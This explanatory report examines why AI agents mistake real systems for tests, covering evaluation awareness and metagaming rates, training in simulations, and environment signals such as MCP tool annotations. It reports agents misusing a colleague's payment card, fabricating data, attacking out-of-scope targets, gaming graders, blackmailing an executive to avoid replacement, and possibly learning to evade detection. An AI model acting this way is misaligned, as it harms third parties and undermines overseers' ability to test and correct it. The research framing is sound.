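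The two lowest rates are for metagaming, OpenAI's term for reasoning about grading, rewards or oversight that are not part of the situation as presented to the model. In its study, OpenAI used a monitor to flag possible cases and counted only those that a person confirmed. A model can metagame without suspecting a test. For example, a model that obeys an instruction only because a monitor might catch it disobeying is metagaming, even if it knows it is talking to a real user.

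| Rate | Where | What OpenAI counted |
|---|---|---|
| 5.4% | Real production traffic | Records that GPT-5.2 classified as evaluation-like when asked |
| 0.76% | Internal Codex traffic from several models | Records whose chain of thought showed evaluation awareness |
| About 0.03% | ChatGPT | Single replies with metagaming that a person confirmed |
| About 0.01% | Internal Codex traffic | Whole conversations with metagaming that a person confirmed |

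These rates cannot be ranked or averaged. Both Codex figures describe coding work inside OpenAI, but they differ by a factor of about 76 because the company looked for different things in traffic from different models and checked only one set of results by hand. The two metagaming rates also have different units. If a ChatGPT conversation had ten replies and each had an independent 0.03% chance of metagaming, about 0.3% of conversations would contain metagaming, thirty times the Codex rate. OpenAI warns that metagaming rates are not comparable between models.

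None of the four rates measures how often agents treated a real system as disposable. A model may mention that it might be graded and still handle a customer's files carefully. It may also wreck a database without ever writing the word "test".

Newer models suspect tests more often, at least in OpenAI's replays of past Codex tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol showed evaluation awareness in 2.8% of replays and GPT-6 Astra in 9.6%. The tools in the replays were simulated, so a suspicious model was partly right and these figures are not error rates. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed even more signs of evaluation awareness. Mowshowitz expects future Astra models to always be aware of evaluations unless OpenAI changes its approach.

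That trend could mean that models are getting better at telling tests from real use, or that they are becoming more inclined to call anything a test. Better judgement would raise the share of tests they recognise and lower the share of real work they mistake for tests, while a stronger inclination would raise both. To tell which is happening, OpenAI would have to publish both rates for each new model, as it did for GPT-5.2.

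### Practice in places that are not real

During reinforcement learning, a model may attempt the same kind of task thousands of times, and many attempts go wrong. Developers therefore train it mostly on mock websites, invented companies and copies of software that they can reset. Anthropic suggests that this may bias its models towards concluding that they are in a simulation whenever they are uncertain.

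The bias would be accurate during training, where the model acquired it. If 999 of every 1,000 training tasks are simulated, a model that assumes every task is simulated is right 99.9% of the time. After release, it may work almost entirely on real systems, and the same assumption would then be wrong almost every time.

Reinforcement learning also gives the model little opportunity to unlearn the habit. To do so, the model would have to act on a false belief that a system is simulated, damage something real and lose reward for it, which developers have good reason to avoid.

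Anthropic searched its training records for episodes in which a model excused bad conduct by saying that its surroundings were simulated. In about one in 4,000 of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model used this excuse for reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour. These episodes were concentrated in a subset of computer-use tasks, in which the model operates websites and applications through their graphical interfaces.

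Many of those tasks were faulty, and some could not be solved in the intended way. Models that kept trying had only bad options left, and they invented data, guessed large numbers of passwords, reset other accounts' passwords and bypassed warnings. In one episode, Mythos 5 had to buy a ticket but had no payment card of its own. It wrote that using a colleague's card without clear authorisation might be financial misuse, then used the card because this was "a sandbox anyway".

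The model was right that the shop was simulated, so no reward or penalty in that environment could have shown it otherwise. But training can discourage the further inference that misusing a card is acceptable in a simulation. That inference is also more dangerous than the belief itself, because a model that accepts it will think misuse is allowed whenever it mistakes a real system for a simulation.

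Within the affected families of tasks, the excuse fell from about 0.65% of Mythos 5's episodes early in training to 0.14% late in training. Anthropic interprets this decline as a sign that its environments were not consistently rewarding the behaviour. This inference is reasonable, but the search could only find excuses that the model put into words.

A comparison with Claude Opus 5 weakens the evidence linking these episodes to the PyPI attack. Late in training, Opus 5 used the excuse in about 0.21% of episodes in these tasks, somewhat more often than Mythos 5, but its reasoning was much less biased than Mythos 5's in Anthropic's later tests. If practising the excuse had produced the bias, Opus 5 should have shown at least as much of it as Mythos 5.

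The simulation excuse was also rare among the arguments models used to get around constraints. Anthropic used another classifier to look for episodes in which a model recognised a constraint, argued its way around it and then broke it. The classifier flagged 3.4% of Mythos 5's episodes early in training and 2.0% late in training. In 42.1% of the flagged episodes, the model argued that the tests would not check for the violation. In others, it invented reasons to give up, guessed at the answer key or found loopholes in the rules. It claimed that the situation was not real in only 0.5% of the flagged episodes. That is between 0.01% and 0.02% of all episodes, which roughly agrees with the 0.025% from the separate search.

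Faulty tasks can do harm without changing what a model believes about its surroundings. They encourage reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the task to earn a high score instead of doing what the designers wanted. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack and tested its models in it. None of the eight production models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to be more willing to reward hack carried it out in 38% of runs. The instructions had stated that exploiting an unrelated flaw would not count, so this model's problem was probably a willingness to cross boundaries, not confusion about where it was.

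### Learning to think about the grader

The most common argument in Anthropic's records is that the tests would not check, which is an argument about grading. OpenAI found that reasoning about grading can increase during training even when nobody intends to teach it.

Its researchers studied a stretch of o3's reinforcement learning that was meant to improve the model's abilities and came before any safety training. At several points they gave the model tests of alignment, which this training did not cover. In its chain of thought, the model identified 2% of these as alignment tests early on and 20.6% by the end. The share stayed at zero on tests of ability, so the model had not simply learned to call everything an alignment test. Metagaming, the broader category, rose on both kinds of test.

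In a scenario that tempted the model to falsify a log, metagaming became steadily more common while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same, so longer chains of thought do not explain the rise. The model's actions changed too, as it increasingly searched its environment for a grader it assumed was there.

Models may lean towards thinking they are in a test because reasoning about tests raises their scores during training. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever the grader accepts, so a model that works out what the grader checks can score better at coding, games and most other tasks. OpenAI suspects that large amounts of such training will favour metagaming in any sufficiently capable model.

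A model that has learned to look for a grader may expect one wherever it works, even though ordinary users usually just want the work done and have set no hidden test. The model can then damage a real file to satisfy a check it has imagined. This error differs slightly from mistaking the file for a fake, and o3's results do not show that one leads to the other. But in both cases the model assumes that the task is an exercise with no consequences beyond its result.

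The model's incentives also affected how much it reasoned about tests. In one scenario, OpenAI told the model that it was in an evaluation and that a score above a threshold would stop its deployment. Over training, the model reasoned more and more about being evaluated. When OpenAI reversed the rule, so that a score below the threshold would stop deployment, this reasoning did not increase. A single rate of test suspicion for a model therefore doesn't show the large differences between tasks.

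Later alignment training did not reliably remove metagaming. Between the end of the ability training and the released o3, it fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% in an impossible coding task, and it rose from 23.5% to 54.5% in the scenario with the deployment threshold. In the log scenario it dropped from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misconduct almost disappeared too. OpenAI has not yet been able to tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had learned to stop writing about the grader.

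More recent models show the same pattern more weakly. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Sol describes a slight overall rise in metagaming during training, with wide variation between datasets, and the card for GPT-6 Astra reports much the same. By contrast, excuses about simulation became rarer during the training of Anthropic's Mythos 5. These findings are compatible, since a model can think more about graders while using one particular excuse less.

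The text models learn from before reinforcement learning may also contribute, because it includes a great deal of internet writing about how developers train and test AI. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, argues that detailed knowledge of specific tests, training environments and oversight methods makes metagaming more useful, and proposes filtering it out of the training text of potentially dangerous models. As an example of such knowledge, Cam cites a report that Claude Mythos 5.2 reasoned about how a particular training algorithm reinforces behaviour. Cam acknowledges that the case for filtering rests largely on intuition and conceptual argument. The research group Geodesic is now running experiments on it.

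Filtering text about benchmarks out of the training data would at best remove part of the problem, because a model could still learn from thousands of practice tasks that its work is always scored.

### Why the true date can look false

How a model learns about time can explain why Mythos 5 took the correct year, 2026, as a sign of a simulation. A language model learns most of what it knows from text collected up to a certain date, its training cutoff. The developer then spends months on further training and testing, and people use the model for months or years after its release. Every real conversation therefore takes place after the cutoff. The model has no sense of the time that has passed since then, and if it assumes that the last period it read about is the present, the true date will seem to be in the future.

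The training text probably makes this worse. People keep writing about any given month for years afterwards, so the last months before the cutoff are thinly covered and the model may place its cutoff too early. When text from before the cutoff mentions a later date, the date is usually part of a plan, a forecast or a piece of fiction.

In one of the scenarios Anthropic built to provoke biased reasoning, the environment gave the date as 1 August 2026. The model wrote that the environment "claims" this date, and reasoned that on the real internet it would be 2025 and security certificates would carry 2025 dates. It concluded that the environment was simulated, which was correct. But the same argument would have led to the same conclusion on any real website that August, because a newly issued certificate there would also have carried a 2026 date.

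A model could avoid this mistake by estimating how long after its training cutoff it is likely to be in use. Suppose its training text ends in December 2025, its developer releases it at the start of June 2026, and people use it for a year. Every real conversation then takes place 5 to 17 months after the cutoff, so the model should expect dates like August 2026. A test designer might leave the clock correct or invent a date, so a date in that window is neutral or slight evidence that the situation is real. A date before the cutoff would be a better reason for suspicion, since it would appear in real use only if a clock was wrong.

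Being sure of the wrong year can lead a model to dismiss every news page, certificate, log entry and software release that carries the true date. Stating the date in the prompt helps only if the model trusts the prompt.

### Training a model to accept failure

Anthropic's best evidence that training can change biased reasoning comes from environments it designed to teach models where to stop. In one type, Anthropic adds a legitimate obstacle that makes an ordinary task impossible. The model earns reward only if it accepts failure and does not try to get around the obstacle. A faulty computer-use task can instead teach the model to get around obstacles if its grader accepts a result obtained by improper means.

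Anthropic had early versions of a few such environments when it trained Mythos 5, but it doubted their quality and had some weak evidence that they made the model lazy. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with them and another without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic usually saw between training runs. Staff found that version much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

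After the incidents, Anthropic resumed training from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) midway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning, this time with a larger and more varied set of alignment environments. It then compared the new model with the released one, which was trained from the same checkpoint. Another model graded both for biased reasoning in simulated scenarios, from 1 (best) to 10.

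| Version of Mythos 5 | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Shared checkpoint, midway through training | 5.2 | 6 |
| Continued with more alignment environments | 2.8 | 2 |
| Released model | 4.1 | 4 |

Both branches improved on the checkpoint. The mean fell by 1.1 points in the released model, which did not have the extra environments, and by 2.4 in the other branch. So a little under half of the better branch's improvement might have happened anyway, and the extra environments may account for the remaining 1.3 points.

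Anthropic now says it is reasonably confident that removing the environments was a mistake, which it attributes to imperfect information. It no longer believes the environments did much to make the model lazy, and it thinks removing them probably contributed to Mythos 5 being unusually misaligned compared with newer models.

The experiment does not measure exactly how much harm that decision did. The new branch had a broader set of environments than the few early ones Anthropic had removed, so restoring only those few might have helped less. The released version was also trained with changed rewards, which penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. This could matter for an agent that is unsure whether a system is real, because asking is one of the few ways it can find out. Anthropic does not report testing the two changes separately.

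The scores also reflect more than whether a model believed it was in a simulation. A model scored badly for explaining away signs that its target was real, but also for reinterpreting a clear prohibition, for example by arguing that publishing a package to a registry was not an attack on the registry. The branch with better scores may have become more honest about rules without becoming better at recognising a real system.

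Scores from other models complicate the explanation further. On Anthropic's biased-reasoning scenarios, where higher scores are worse, Mythos 5 had a mean score of 4.0. Anthropic's production models from Claude Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.8 scored between about 4.5 and 5.9, but Claude Mythos Preview, which came shortly before Mythos 5, scored about 2.4. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 scored 1.7 and 1.6. Biased reasoning was not new in Mythos 5, but it had worsened after a marked improvement. Since the alignment environments were still early versions when Anthropic trained Mythos 5, Mythos Preview was probably trained without them too. If so, their absence cannot explain why Mythos 5 did worse than Mythos Preview.

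Anthropic found no single root cause for the bias and says it does not fully understand why the problem was so severe in Mythos 5. It is plausible that training in simulations leads models to expect them, but the evidence comes mainly from searching the records of training runs that differed in many ways. A stronger test would train two copies of a model that differed only in how much of their training involved real systems, and count how often each mistook real work for a test.

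## Ways of telling an agent which environment it is in

A model that tends to expect a test needs clear evidence when it is working on a real system. Developers can supply that evidence through environment signals, which include any label, banner, credential or instruction that indicates which environment an agent is in. Most kinds of signal are older than AI agents, because programmers also needed to avoid charging real credit cards during tests or deleting the wrong database.

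A signal is more reliable when it is closely tied to whatever determines what a command will affect. The word "staging" can appear in a prompt even when the command goes to production, but a payment service's test key can only make test payments. The table ranks the signals by this reasoning, not by experimental results.

| Signal, weakest first | Who sets it | Whether the agent sees it when it acts | A common failure |
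|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence in the system prompt | The developer who deploys the agent | It may be hundreds of turns back | The same prompt runs in every environment |
| Name of a host or database | The team that runs the system | Only if the command or its output includes the name | Both environments use one name |
| Tool description or "destructive" mark | The tool's author | The description usually, the mark often not | It describes the action but not the environment |
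| Banner in tool output | Whoever runs the system | Yes, if it appears just before the action | Most systems have no banner |
| Reserved example domain | The test's designer | Yes, if the address is visible | Real systems also contain example addresses |
| Separate test and live keys | The service that issues them | Often not, because a setting hides the key | The agent finds a live key and uses it |
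| Dry run | The tool's author provides it, and the agent or user turns it on | Yes, in the result | The agent leaves the option out |
| Environment name returned by the tool | Whoever runs the target system | Yes, just before the action | The tool reads the name from a faulty setting |

### Conventions from ordinary software development

A system prompt contains the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before any user's request. The blog essay *The Dev Environment Your Agent Treated as Production* argues that teams often use one system prompt everywhere because nobody wants to maintain several. The settings differ between staging and production, but the agent reads the same instructions in both. The essay recommends naming the environment near the top of the prompt and generating separate tool descriptions for each environment.

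This is sensible advice, but the essay offers no measurements, and its opening example mixes details of the PocketOS and DataTalks.Club deletions. The essay also claims that a model with no label will assume it is in production, because most writing about databases is about live ones. Models in the security tests tended to assume the opposite. Coding work and hacking exercises may well prompt different assumptions, but in both cases an agent without a label has to rely on what it learned in training.

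Names such as "orders-staging" and "orders-production" are helpful if the agent sees them. Often it sees only a generic name like Replit's DATABASE_URL.

Internet standards reserve names ending in .test and .example, along with domains such as example.com, for testing and documentation. Nobody can register these names, so a fictional company with an address ending in .example cannot share that address with a real organisation. This would have prevented the coincidence in Irregular's test of an OpenAI model, where the fictional target's name matched a real domain. An agent could still search for companies with a similar name, as Opus 4.7 did, but it would see that the real company's address differed from the one in its task. Evaluators who want a realistic test may avoid reserved names, because such names reveal that the company is invented.

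A reserved name is weak evidence of whether the system it appears in is real or a test. The real company that Opus 4.7 attacked had accounts with addresses such as "ctf@example.com".

Separate keys for test and live systems are more reliable. The payment company Stripe starts its secret test keys with "sk_test_" and its live ones with "sk_live_". The prefix always matches the effect, because the key determines whether money moves. But developers usually store keys in settings and refer to them by name, so an agent may use a key without seeing its prefix. Separate keys also don't help if an agent looks for another key when the first one fails, as the PocketOS agent did.

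A dry run shows what a command would do without doing it. Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, offers two kinds. One only prints what the command would send, while the other sends the request to the server, which checks it but saves nothing. The second is better evidence about the environment because the reply comes from the system that would carry out the real command. Terraform's list of planned changes serves a similar purpose, but only if someone reads it. In Grigorev's case, automatic approval meant the changes could go ahead without anyone reading the list.

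### Marking tools as destructive

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a shared way to connect agents to tools. A server offers the tools, and the software that runs the agent, called the client, passes the agent's calls to the server. Each tool has a description and can have annotations, short labels about its behaviour. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a post on the project's official blog, explains the four yes-or-no hints that a server can give in these annotations.

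| Hint | What "yes" means | Default if the server gives no hint |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | No |
| destructiveHint | The tool's changes may delete or overwrite things | Yes |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call has no further effect | No |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with things outside a closed domain | Yes |

The defaults are deliberately cautious, so a client should treat an unlabelled tool as potentially destructive. But many servers provide no hints, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

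None of the hints identifies the environment. A tool that deletes customer records would be marked destructive in both staging and production. The openWorldHint comes closest because it describes what a tool can reach, but a tool that works only inside one company's database has a closed domain even if the database is live.

The agent may not see the hints. The Model Context Protocol's Python documentation says that annotations describe a tool to clients, while the ordinary description can help the model understand the tool. A developer who wants the agent to know that a tool acts on production should say so in the description.

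Clients mostly use the hints to decide when to ask a person for confirmation. According to *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026), OpenAI's Codex required approval in October 2026 for any tool call marked as destructive, while Anthropic's Claude Code excluded certain critical removals from automatic approval. But the person may know no more about the environment than the agent does. Under the Model Context Protocol's 2025 specification, clients should show users a tool's inputs before calling it, but those inputs look the same in staging and production if the database address is in the server's own settings.

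Hints are also easy to falsify. A server's operator can mark a tool as read-only even if it deletes files. When the maintainers first discussed annotations, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked what a client could do with information it could not trust. They decided to call every annotation a hint and to require clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The maintainers recommend network controls or sandboxing where a guarantee is necessary.

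### No shared environment label in MCP

MCP has no standard label for whether a tool acts on staging or production. The protocol's July 2026 revision kept the same four hints, and Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no new field for the environment. MCP is the obvious place for a shared standard because it is widely used. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that developers download MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month. Another protocol might define such a label, but MCP clients would not automatically recognise it.

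The Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, from April 2026, set up a group to consider new annotations, but environment labels do not seem to be a priority. The charter lists draft proposals on trust, governance and other matters, and none of their titles refers to environments. The group is also considering whether annotations should be able to change between calls and whether tool results should carry them. Both changes would make environment labels more useful, because one tool can act on different environments at different times.

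A company that runs both the server and the client can add its own environment label. MCP tools have a _meta field for extra information, where the company could record "staging" or "production". Other companies' clients would ignore the label because they wouldn't recognise it. Since July 2026, servers should also identify themselves in every result, so a company could put the environment in the server's name, though it doesn't have to.

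*SEP-1862*, a draft by Sam Morrow of GitHub (2025), is the closest thing to a standard way of labeling the environment at the moment an agent acts. It proposes that a client could send the server a tool's name and intended inputs before making the call, and the server would reply with annotations for that exact call. For example, a file tool that can both read and delete must currently be marked destructive, but under the proposal the server could mark a particular read as harmless. Morrow wants to reduce unnecessary confirmation requests, and the draft does not include an environment label. The same exchange could carry one, however, because the server could identify which database the call would reach.

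The draft allows clients to skip this check. Morrow gives the example of a user who has turned off confirmations, for whom the answer would make no difference. But an agent that runs without confirmations most needs to learn from the tool which environment it is in, because no person will look at the command before it runs.

The maintainers' criteria for new annotations may explain why an environment label does not fit easily. The maintainers ask whether an annotation is a hint, which is useful even if some servers get it wrong, or a contract, which is useful only if it is true. They think contracts belong in the systems that control access. An environment label falls between the two, because a false "staging" label could lead an agent to delete live data, while a false "production" label would usually only waste time.

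### Absent, wrong and outdated signals

Real systems are rarely labeled as real, so a missing label is weak evidence of a test. Suppose that one production system in ten shows a warning banner and no staging system does. An agent that starts with a 50% probability of production and sees no banner should lower it only to about 47%. An agent that takes the missing banner as proof of a test will be wrong about nine out of ten production systems.

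Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, which was wrong. The statement was not linked to the network's actual settings, so it stayed the same when the network was misconfigured.

A wrong signal can do more damage than a missing one because it changes how an agent interprets everything else. If an agent is certain that it is offline, it has to conclude that every website it reaches is a copy. Test software could avoid this error by checking the connection before each run and stating the result in the prompt.

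A signal that was true when written can also become false before the agent relies on it. After the internal research model's target machine shut down, for example, the model was following instructions to find something that no longer existed.

MCP's July 2026 revision creates another way for labels to become outdated. Servers must now specify how long a client may cache their tool list. If a team switches a server from staging to production during that time, the client may keep showing the agent the old descriptions. Context compaction also leaves an outdated label when the summary records "working in staging" and the agent later moves to a production task.

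### Why a claim that "this is only a test" should carry little weight

Anyone who can put text in front of an agent can tell it that it is in a test, and a person who wants a careful agent to do something harmful has a good reason to say this. A test key is harder to forge than a written claim, because only the service that issues the keys can make one that works.

The agent also has trouble telling who wrote the claim. MCP's maintainers warn that language models cannot reliably distinguish a user's instructions from those an attacker has planted in a web page, an e-mail or a calendar event. Researchers have demonstrated the problem with a malicious description in a calendar event. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) lists websites, documentation and search results as possible sources of planted instructions, and the destruction of data as one possible result. OpenAI trained that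 model to ignore such instructions but also relies on sandboxing and other protections outside the model.

A claim that an environment is a test is evidence of a test only if it appears more often in tests than in real systems. If attackers plant the claim mainly on real systems, it is evidence that the system is real.

A user's claim about the environment deserves more weight than one on a web page, because the user may well know the project. But users can mislead an agent without meaning to. Lemkin called his Replit app a demo, although its data was real. A user also cannot vouch for systems that belong to someone else. If the work is a test, the person in charge can usually show this with something harder to fake, such as a test key or a separate copy of the database.

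People can claim that a system is live as easily as they can claim it is a test. An agent should give more weight to the claim that it is live, because mistaking a test for a real system usually does little harm. Someone could exploit this caution to obstruct the agent's work, but that is normally easier to fix than a deletion.

### How quickly a reminder loses its effect

Even a true and trustworthy signal may not affect an action that comes much later. Anthropic tested this using the transcript of Mythos 5's attempt to publish a malicious package. It added a user message saying that only systems named in the task were in scope and that the model should not interact with any others, then reran the model from points close to its harmful actions.

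| Model turns between the reminder and the action | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| One | 55% |
| Two | 45% |
| Three | 40% |
| No reminder given | 0% |

The reminder stayed in the model's context in every replay that included it, so context compaction cannot explain the decline. Anthropic suspects what it calls a momentum effect, in which the model kept going partly because it was already on that course. After one or more further turns, the transcript also contained the work the model had done since the reminder, so its most recent example of what to do next was to continue. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the incidents involving Opus 4.7 and the internal research model.

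The share of replays that stopped fell by 35 percentage points after the first turn, ten after the second and five after the third. Three turns are too few to tell whether the share would level off near 40% or keep falling towards zero. This matters for system prompts because, in a long run, the agent is soon many turns past its opening instructions.

The experiment concerned scope rather than the environment, and the model was already pursuing a harmful plan. An ordinary coding agent that reads "this is production" before it starts on a plan may remember it for longer. Still, the result is a good reason to repeat an important signal immediately before an irreversible action, which is when the banner forbidding access appeared in the Opus 4.7 replays.

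### One deletion request with three different signals

Suppose a theatre's developer asks an agent to "clean up the old bookings". The developer means the staging database, but a settings file contains the production address. The agent decides to delete every booking more than a year old, although the request does not mention deletion. OpenAI warns that simple instructions such as "clean the folder" can hide commands that destroy data.

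In the first version, the agent has no environment label. It finds thousands of bookings, a few of them under "Test Customer", a name that could appear in either database. If staging and production were equally likely at the start, the probability that the database is production is still about 50%. Under the earlier rule for an action whose possible harm is 99 times its benefit, the agent should stop whenever this probability is above 1%. Even an agent that put the probability at 5% should not delete anything yet.

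In the second version, the system prompt says "You are working in staging." Suppose this sentence appears in 99% of the theatre's staging sessions and, because people sometimes copy the wrong prompt, in 2% of its production sessions. The odds of production are then 2 to 99, or a probability of about 2%. That is much lower than it was without the label, but still too high to justify the deletion. An agent that acts on the more probable answer will delete the live bookings.

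In the third version, the prompt has the same label, but before deleting anything, the deletion tool returns the word "production", the database's name and the number of bookings it would delete. Suppose the tool reports the wrong environment only once in 10,000 calls. This output is then 9,999 times as likely if the database is production as if it is staging. Multiplying the earlier odds of 2 to 99 by 9,999 gives about 202 to 1, so the probability of production rises from 2% to 99.5%. The agent now has a clear reason to stop and report that the prompt's label conflicts with the tool's output.

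This calculation assumes that the two signals fail independently. If the tool copies the environment name from the same settings as the prompt, one mistake makes both wrong. The tool should instead get the name from the system that holds the data. Storing the name as a record inside the database is also risky, because a team that copies production into staging every night will copy the record too, and staging will be labeled "production". That mistake is safe at first, but people and agents who keep seeing a false warning may learn to ignore it.

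The address could also change between the tool's answer and the deletion. The blog essay on environment labels suggests that the agent should include the environment it expects in the call itself, so that the software can refuse the call if it reaches a different one. In the theatre's case, the agent would ask to delete old bookings in staging and learn from the refusal that it had reached production, before any bookings were deleted.

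## Tests that depend on agents not recognising them

An agent would be safer if it had a reliable signal that it was in production, but that signal would also spoil many tests. Alignment testers want to know how an agent behaves when it thinks the consequences are real. If every real system carries a mark that tests lack, the agent can recognise a test by the missing mark.

### What a mark of production gives away

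Suppose that an agent meets equal numbers of tests and deployments, say 1,000 of each. Every deployment carries the mark, and testers copy it into each test with probability q. The agent then meets 1,000 marked deployments and, on average, 1,000q marked tests, so the chance that a marked situation is a deployment is 1,000 / (1,000 + 1,000q), or 1/(1 + q).

| Share of tests that copy the mark (q) | Chance that a marked situation is real | Share of tests that the missing mark reveals |
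|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 0% |

When q is 0, the agent always knows when it could do real damage, but it also recognises every test. When q is 1, the agent can't recognise any test by a missing mark, but the mark is also no evidence that a situation is real.

A small q is a reasonable compromise. If q is 0.1, an agent that sees the mark thinks it is 91% likely to be in production, so it has good reason to be careful, and testers still get 100 marked tests out of 1,000. They learn little about alignment from the other 900 but can use them to measure ability.

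The mark's reliability also depends on how common tests are. If only one situation in 1,000 were a test, a marked situation would be 99.9% likely to be real even if every test carried the mark. After release, a widely used model probably handles far more real tasks than tests, so testers could copy the mark in every test without making it much less reliable.

In training, by contrast, if 999 of every 1,000 tasks are simulated and a tenth of the simulated ones carry the mark, a marked task is only about 1% likely to be real, so a model trained on them would have good reason to ignore the mark. For the mark to work, a developer would have to keep it out of nearly all simulated training tasks, which would leave the model little practice in responding to it.

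The calculation assumes that the agent believes the mark and has no other evidence. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) used a system prompt to tell models that they were in deployment, yet the models still put the probability that they were being evaluated at 15% to 55%. By the formula, an agent should put it at 15% if testers copy the mark into about 18% of tests. Even if testers copied the mark into every test (q = 1), the formula would give less than 55%, so some models must have started out expecting a test.

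Prompts written in the style of AI researchers raised the models' suspicion by a further 13% to 27%, so copying a mark is not enough to hide a test if the rest of the prompt still reads like an experiment. The models' suspicion was reasonable, since they were being tested.

### Two suspicions with opposite effects

Hiding a test is harder because different kinds of suspicion have different effects. Under the earlier rule, continuing an attack makes sense if (1 − p)B is greater than pH, where p is the probability that the target is a real outsider, B is the benefit of continuing and H is the harm to a real target. A model that thinks its target is simulated lowers p, so the attack looks more acceptable.

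A model that suspects an alignment test has another possible loss to weigh. If a is the probability that someone is checking for misconduct and C is what the model would lose if caught, the attack makes sense only if (1 − p)B is greater than pH + aC. Suppose B is 1, H is 99 and p, the probability that the target is real, is 0.5%. Without the aC term, the model attacks because 0.995 is greater than 0.495. If it also sees a 10% chance of an alignment test and C is 10, the second number rises to 1.495 and the model doesn't attack, even though its estimate of p hasn't changed.

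Tests therefore tend to overstate misconduct when a model has the first suspicion and understate it when a model has the second. One model can have both, and testers have no reason to assume that the effects cancel out.

The best-known early result on models' suspicion of a test comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which put models in charge of a fictional company's e-mail. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs of one version. Anthropic had deliberately closed off milder options, so this figure does not estimate what the model would do in an ordinary office.

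In a further experiment, Anthropic told Claude to assess, before acting, whether it was in a test. Claude misbehaved less when it said it was in a test and more when it said the situation was real. Claude gave its assessment and chose its action in the same run, so the result does not prove that the assessment caused the choice. A model that recognises a blackmail scenario as an ethics test can guess which answer the examiner wants. But in a hacking exercise, the examiner wants the model to capture the flag, and judging the target to be simulated removes the main objection to attacking it.

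Several later models did much better on these scenarios. *From 8B to Frontier* reports blackmail rates of 0–1% for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and three Claude models released in 2026, even when the prompt said that no human would review their actions, but 94% for DeepSeek V3.2. The low rates may reflect better training, but Anthropic had published its methods, so the newer models may also have recognised a well-known test.

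OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares evaluations in which a model reasons about its grading to contaminated evaluations, which the model saw during training. In both cases, a good score may show only that the model knew what the test measured.

METR raised a related worry in June 2026, after it detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had evaluated with the same software. METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. METR wrote that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to evade detection.

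GPT-6 Astra, released that September, misbehaved much less in several of OpenAI's tests. In one, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and planted a second flag in a system outside the assigned target. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden system in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning effort, and Astra never did.

But Astra also suspected tests more often. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra voiced evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment. Apollo Research (2026) regards evaluation awareness as a by-product of a general ability to reason about one's circumstances. If so, it will probably grow as models become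 more capable.

### Eight models in 100 simulated exercises

AISI's evaluation using 100 invented security scenarios shows both distortions. Each scenario gave a model a hacking exercise, a list of networks in scope and a summary of many failed attempts. Internet access appeared to have been left open by accident, so the model could try to attack outside software projects, as the agents in the July incident had done. Another model, Claude Opus 5, simulated the results of every tool call, so nobody outside could be harmed.

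Järviniemi and colleagues counted how often each model reached the last of five stages, an attempt to deliver malicious code to a target outside the scope. They also looked at why models stopped before that stage.

| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
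| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because an attack looked impractical, so it might attack if the task were easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or out of scope. Opus 4.8's rate may be too low, because it ran out of context in 153 of its 200 runs.

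Mythos 5 rarely suggested while working that the exercise was an alignment test, but when the investigators asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it named alignment as at least part of the purpose in 45% of answers. Newer Claude models recognised the purpose much more often, both while working and when asked. Attacks fell sharply in these same models, so Järviniemi and colleagues cannot confidently credit the fall to better alignment.

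Astra's result may be distorted the other way. It correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for each of the others, and it may have attacked partly because it thought nobody would be harmed. Only 11% of runs lacked such a statement, so at least 21 points of Astra's 32% attack rate, or about 65% of its attacks, must come from runs where it had called the results fabricated.

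The statement does not fully excuse those attacks. Astra also reasoned about possible real-world harm in 99% of its attacking runs, so it rarely dismissed the risk altogether.

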